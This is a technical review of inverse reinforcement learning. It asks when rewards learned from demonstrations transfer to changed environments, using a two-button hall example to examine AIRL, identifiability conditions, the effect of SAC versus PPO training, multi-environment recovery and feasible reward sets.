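Suppose a person stands in a hall with two buttons. Button L leads to a room worth 1 and button R to a room worth 0. Without discounting, the hall has a value of 1, so pressing L has an advantage of 0 and pressing R has an advantage of −1.

The per-step discriminator of adversarial IRL learns exactly these numbers if its reward may depend on both state and action, because its best output is the expert's advantage. (With the soft maximum they are −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by the same amount.) The advantage is the true reward shaped with the optimal value function as the potential:

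$$A^*(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s).$$

Klassen points out that this potential makes the optimal value of every state zero, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. This makes the advantage a convenient reward for imitation, and it explains why imitation scores can be good despite the problem.

If an electrician now swaps the wires, the learned reward still gives 0 for L and −1 for R, so a new policy trained on it presses L and ends up in the worthless room. A policy trained on a reward that depends on the room would press R instead. Before the swap, both rewards predicted the same behaviour.

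Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how many such rewards there are. For a MaxEnt expert with policy $\pi$, pick any function $v$ of the state. The reward

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

then reproduces the policy, and its value function is $v$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward has $nk$ entries and the policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, which leaves one free number per state.

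A reward that also depends on the next state is even less constrained. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that demonstrations put no limit on the reward for a transition that cannot happen. Before the swap, pressing L never led to the worthless room, so a network could assign that transition a reward of 100 and still fit every demonstration. After the swap, pressing L always leads to that room and would earn the reward of 100.

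### Learning the shaping term separately

Fu and colleagues kept the per-step discriminator of adversarial IRL (AIRL) but split its learned function into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

$g$ depends only on the current state, and $h$ acts as a potential. Training adjusts both, but only $g$ is used in the new environment. In the button example, $g$ can be 1 in the good room and 0 elsewhere, while $h$ is 1 in the hall and the good room and 0 in the other room. In the hall, $f$ is then $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ for L and $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ for R, which matches the advantage. Without $h$, a state-only reward would give both buttons the same score, and the discriminator could not fit the expert.

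Two theorems support the design. Both assume that the true reward depends only on the state.

By the sufficiency theorem, if a learned state-only reward gives the right policy in the training environment, and the transitions there satisfy a "decomposability condition", then it equals the true reward plus a constant. It therefore also gives the right policy under any other transitions. By the necessity theorem, any reward that gives the right policy under all possible transitions must be state-only. The proof of necessity uses a loop much like the two-button example. After the swap, an agent that follows the action-dependent reward collects a negative reward on every lap.

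Decomposability is a condition on which states can follow which. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, and links carry over in chains. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other. To see why it matters, let the two optimal $Q$-functions differ by $\phi(s)$, as they may when the policies agree. The difference between the learned and the true reward must then satisfy

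$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(s') \mid s,a] - \phi(s) \quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so if each action has one certain outcome, $\phi$ must be equal in all the states that can directly follow $s$. Because the links connect all states, $\phi$ is the same everywhere, and the rewards differ by a constant.

The condition can fail in a simple building, such as one where a hall leads only to two rooms and each room leads only back to the hall. No place leads to both the hall and a room, so the hall is linked to neither room. Adding 2 to the hall's reward and subtracting 2 from each room's leaves the total reward of every round trip unchanged, so without discounting the behaviour is the same. But if the building later changes so that the agent can wait in the hall, the altered reward gives it an extra 2 for every step of waiting, and it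 never visits a room. Letting agents stay in place during training removes this ambiguity, and is one of the ways Fu and colleagues suggest to meet the condition.

The further result that AIRL itself recovers $g = r + \text{constant}$ and $h = V^* + \text{constant}$ assumes that training reaches the best possible discriminator and that each action has only one possible outcome. The sufficiency theorem needs a similar restriction but does not state one. Suppose every button sends the person to a random place in the building. Every state is then linked to every other, but all buttons are equally good whatever the rooms are worth, so the reward cannot be inferred from the person's choices. With random outcomes, only the average of $\phi$ has to agree across actions, which is not enough for the proof.

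### Tests with moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues' simplest test used random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, in which any action in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, while the version whose reward could depend on actions recovered a shaped advantage. When the researchers replaced the transitions and trained new policies, the one trained on the state-only reward was optimal, and the one trained on the other reward was only slightly better than random choice.

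These worlds had random outcomes, so the AIRL theorem does not cover them. The result still makes sense, because the four actions had different random effects. Comparing the actions gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for the 16 values of $\phi$, which is normally more than enough to force $\phi$ to be constant.

In a second test, a point had to pass a wall in a small maze on its left side. For the new policy, the opening was on the right. Only a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The action-dependent rewards encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

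The third test taught a four-legged simulated "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The new policy had to turn the body to face forwards and crawl on the hind legs. The scores are averages over five runs:

| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy from GAIL, carried over unchanged | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory reward on states and actions | −44.8 |
| Whole-trajectory reward on states | −43.4 |
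| AIRL reward on states | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Among the learned rewards in this table, only AIRL's produced forward movement, but its score was just 41% of that achieved with the true reward. Zeng and colleagues' single-loop method later reached 59% on a disabled ant.

In the maze and ant experiments, however, $g$ was a linear function of the state, and only the shaping term and the policy were neural networks. A reward for running forwards is probably close to linear in the ant's state. The experiments support separating reward from shaping, but they provide little evidence about whether a deep reward network would transfer as well.

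Fu and colleagues also report that rewards from the end of adversarial training are hard to optimise from scratch. The reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, so a new policy gets no useful guidance. They reduced this problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

Some later transfer tests measure how well a trained policy transfers, not how well the learned reward does. *oIRL* (2020), which learns a separate reward for each of several sub-policies, reports AIRL scores of 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg and −11.6 on an ant with doubled legs, compared with 335.4 and 142.9 for training on the true reward. But it moved the trained policies to the new bodies without further training, so the scores depend on how well an old gait suits a new body, and a policy trained on a perfect reward could still have scored badly.

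Recent re-optimisation tests also leave the question open. Chen and colleagues' 2025 lunar lander test changed only the wind. In 2026, Ji and colleagues trained new policies on a fixed energy. That energy is the expert's advantage plus a term that depends only on the state, so it would still favour button L after the wires were swapped.

### Does the reinforcement learning algorithm spoil the reward?

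Several groups have reported that AIRL transfers poorly, even when soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data, replaces the original policy optimiser. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replied in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these groups had used SAC at the wrong stage.

The experiments compared soft actor-critic (SAC) with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data, for training the policy during reward learning. Three of the five transfers were between mazes, one was to an ant with disabled legs and one was to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. Transfer was poor whenever SAC had trained the policy during reward learning. The good results held for rewards saved at several randomly chosen points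 late in training, so they do not depend on a lucky stopping time.

With several policy updates for each discriminator update, SAC learned to imitate faster than PPO on four simulated robots and came near the expert's score. Choosing the training algorithm by imitation score would therefore have favored SAC, even though its rewards transferred worse than PPO's.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the entropy bonus in SAC. They prove that if the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also maximises entropy, the learned reward contains the extra term $\gamma\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^*(a' \mid s')]$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus. This term depends on the expert's policy, which in turn depends on the transitions of the training environment. But the theory behind AIRL assumes that the expert also maximises entropy. Fu and colleagues used an entropy bonus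 too, with a weight of 0.1 for the ant and 1.0 for the maze, and their rewards transferred.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), which shares two authors with the first paper, gives another explanation. It argues that reusing old data makes the updates noisier. Its derivation multiplies each update by the ratio between the new and old policies' action probabilities, which standard SAC does not do.

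PPO and SAC differ in both data reuse and the entropy bonus, so the experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried TD3, which reuses data without an entropy bonus and so could have distinguished them, but its gradients vanished during imitation. Five tests with five runs each give decent support for their recipe of PPO first and SAC second, but why it works is still unclear.

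### The rank condition

Both 2024 papers also replace decomposability with a condition on a matrix. Let $P$ contain the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the expert's policy, and let $|\mathcal S|$ be the number of states. They claim that AIRL recovers a transferable reward when

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |\mathcal S| - 1,$$

which means that only constant functions of the state keep their average value from every starting state after one step.

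The derivation averages the equation for $r' - r$ over the expert's actions, which removes the comparison between actions, the only source of information about the reward. It then solves the averaged equation with the difference between the rewards set to zero, although the proof is supposed to determine that difference. The building with random buttons satisfies the rank condition, but the person's choices there reveal nothing about the reward.

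The condition can also fail when the reward is recoverable. Zhang and colleagues present a world with three states. The agent can never leave two of them, and the third leads to all three. The rank is 1 instead of 2, and they conclude that AIRL must fail. They are right if the agent's destination is random. If the agent has a separate, reliable action for each destination, the argument of Fu and colleagues applies and the reward is determined up to a constant.

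Zhang, Zhou and Zhou study how often the rank condition holds when the transition probabilities are unknown. They draw each row of $P$ uniformly at random from all probability distributions and prove that, when there are many states, exactly one singular value of $P - I$ is zero and the others are close to 1. Each zero singular value lowers the rank by one, so the condition holds with high probability and by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with this result.

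Random matrices are a poor model of a maze, however, because in them every state can lead to every other, whereas a robot can move only to neighbouring places. For a random walk left or right along a corridor of 50 cells, the second-smallest singular value is about 0.002. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou do include barriers as blocked transitions, and find that the singular values move away from 1 as the barriers get wider. Because of the gap in the derivation, even a perfect rank result would not show that a reward transfers.

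A state-only reward is determined up to a constant if the actions differ enough, meaning that only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action. Cao and colleagues give general necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that do not depend on actions, extending the results of Fu and colleagues.

### Watching the same person in two buildings

Cao and colleagues show that observing behavior in two environments or under two discount factors can determine the reward up to a constant, even if the reward depends on more than the state.

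In the button example, let $b$ be how much more the person likes pressing L than R, regardless of what happens next. Let $d$ be the value of the room that L leads to before the swap, minus the value of the other room. Under the MaxEnt model without discounting, the log odds of pressing L are $b + d$ before the swap and $b - d$ after it. If the observed log odds are 1.5 before the swap and −0.5 after it, then $b = 0.5$ and $d = 1$. With only the data from before the swap, any $b$ and $d$ that sum to 1.5 would fit.

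Using two discount factors works similarly, because the discount factor affects the weight of the room but not of the button. The same person would have log-odds of 1.4 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.0 with $\gamma = 0.5$, and the two equations again give $b = 0.5$ and $d = 1$. In practice, it is hard to find people who share a reward but discount differently, and harder to know how much their discounting differs.

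*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition on the environments in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second add the same bonus to the reward, at least two rewards fit everything the observer has seen. Two environments are different enough when only trivial potentials add the same bonus in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and covers the case of two experts who differ only in their discount factor. Villin and colleagues' 2026 active method uses the same idea to choose where to collect the next demonstrations.

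### Keeping every reward that fits

Some researchers describe the whole set of rewards consistent with the data instead of selecting one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit $\epsilon$ on how much reward they lose compared with the best possible behaviour. The feasible set contains the rewards under which no demonstrator loses more than their limit.

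Adding a demonstrator can only shrink this set. It is certain to shrink if

$$\epsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|\mathcal Z|},$$

where $\epsilon'$ is the new demonstrator's limit, $\alpha$ is the share of time they spend on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of pairs already visited. Somebody who spends half their time on new pairs, after others have covered 100, must be within 0.005 of optimal. The number looks tiny because Kim and colleagues scale all rewards so that they add up to 1 over every state and action.

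Kim and colleagues also bound how badly the best behaviour can score under any reward left in the set. One bound requires only that a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best behaviour. Another requires no near-optimal demonstrator, as long as the imperfect ones cover enough different behaviour to rule out every badly wrong reward. For both MaxEnt and ranking methods, they construct cases in which the data are nearly good enough to make the first bound zero, yet the chosen reward stays wrong by a fixed amount. Their experiments on grid worlds and on fine-tuning a language model agree with the theory, and their method outperforms the baselines.

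Two ambiguities remain. A reward that is equal everywhere is always feasible, so the method needs extra steps to avoid it. The theory also assumes one fixed environment, so before the wires are swapped, a reward for pressing L and a reward for the good room are both feasible, no matter how many people press the buttons. Handling imperfect experts better therefore does not by itself produce a reward that transfers.

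### Goals that depend on actions

Many goals depend on an agent's actions as well as the states it reaches. Drivers dislike braking hard, and a robot should not waste energy or grip a cup with full force. A state-only reward cannot express such preferences directly. Restricting AIRL to a state-only reward halved its imitation score on the simulated half-cheetah.

Restricting the reward to states can also lead to the wrong policy after the environment changes. Suppose a person likes pressing L for its own sake, with $b = 2$, and cares less about the rooms, with $d = 1$. Before the swap, the log-odds of pressing L are 3. A state-only reward can attribute this preference only to the rooms, so the fit gives $d = 3$ and predicts that the person will strongly prefer R after the swap. The actual log-odds of pressing L after the swap are $2 - 1 = 1$, so the person still prefers L. The action-dependent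 reward, which failed when only the rooms mattered, happens to predict this case correctly.

The necessity theorem assumes that the true reward is state-only, so it does not show that every transferable reward must be state-only. A true reward that depends on actions also gives the right policy in every environment.

Including the last action in the state lets a "state-only" reward penalise hard braking, but it brings back the original problem. Before the swap, the person reaches the good room only by pressing L and the worthless room only by pressing R, so a network that receives both the room and the last button as input can attribute the value to either one. Separating the two explanations requires an observation of somebody reaching the good room by pressing R, which takes a second environment or a fault in the first.

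An engineer with demonstrations from only one environment has to decide in advance which preferences may depend on actions. One workable compromise is to set the action part of the reward by hand and learn the rest, as guided cost learning does with its constant penalty on motor torques. A poor choice for the action part makes the learned part less reliable. For example, if the torque penalty is too low, the learned part has to account for the expert's gentle movements through preferences about states.
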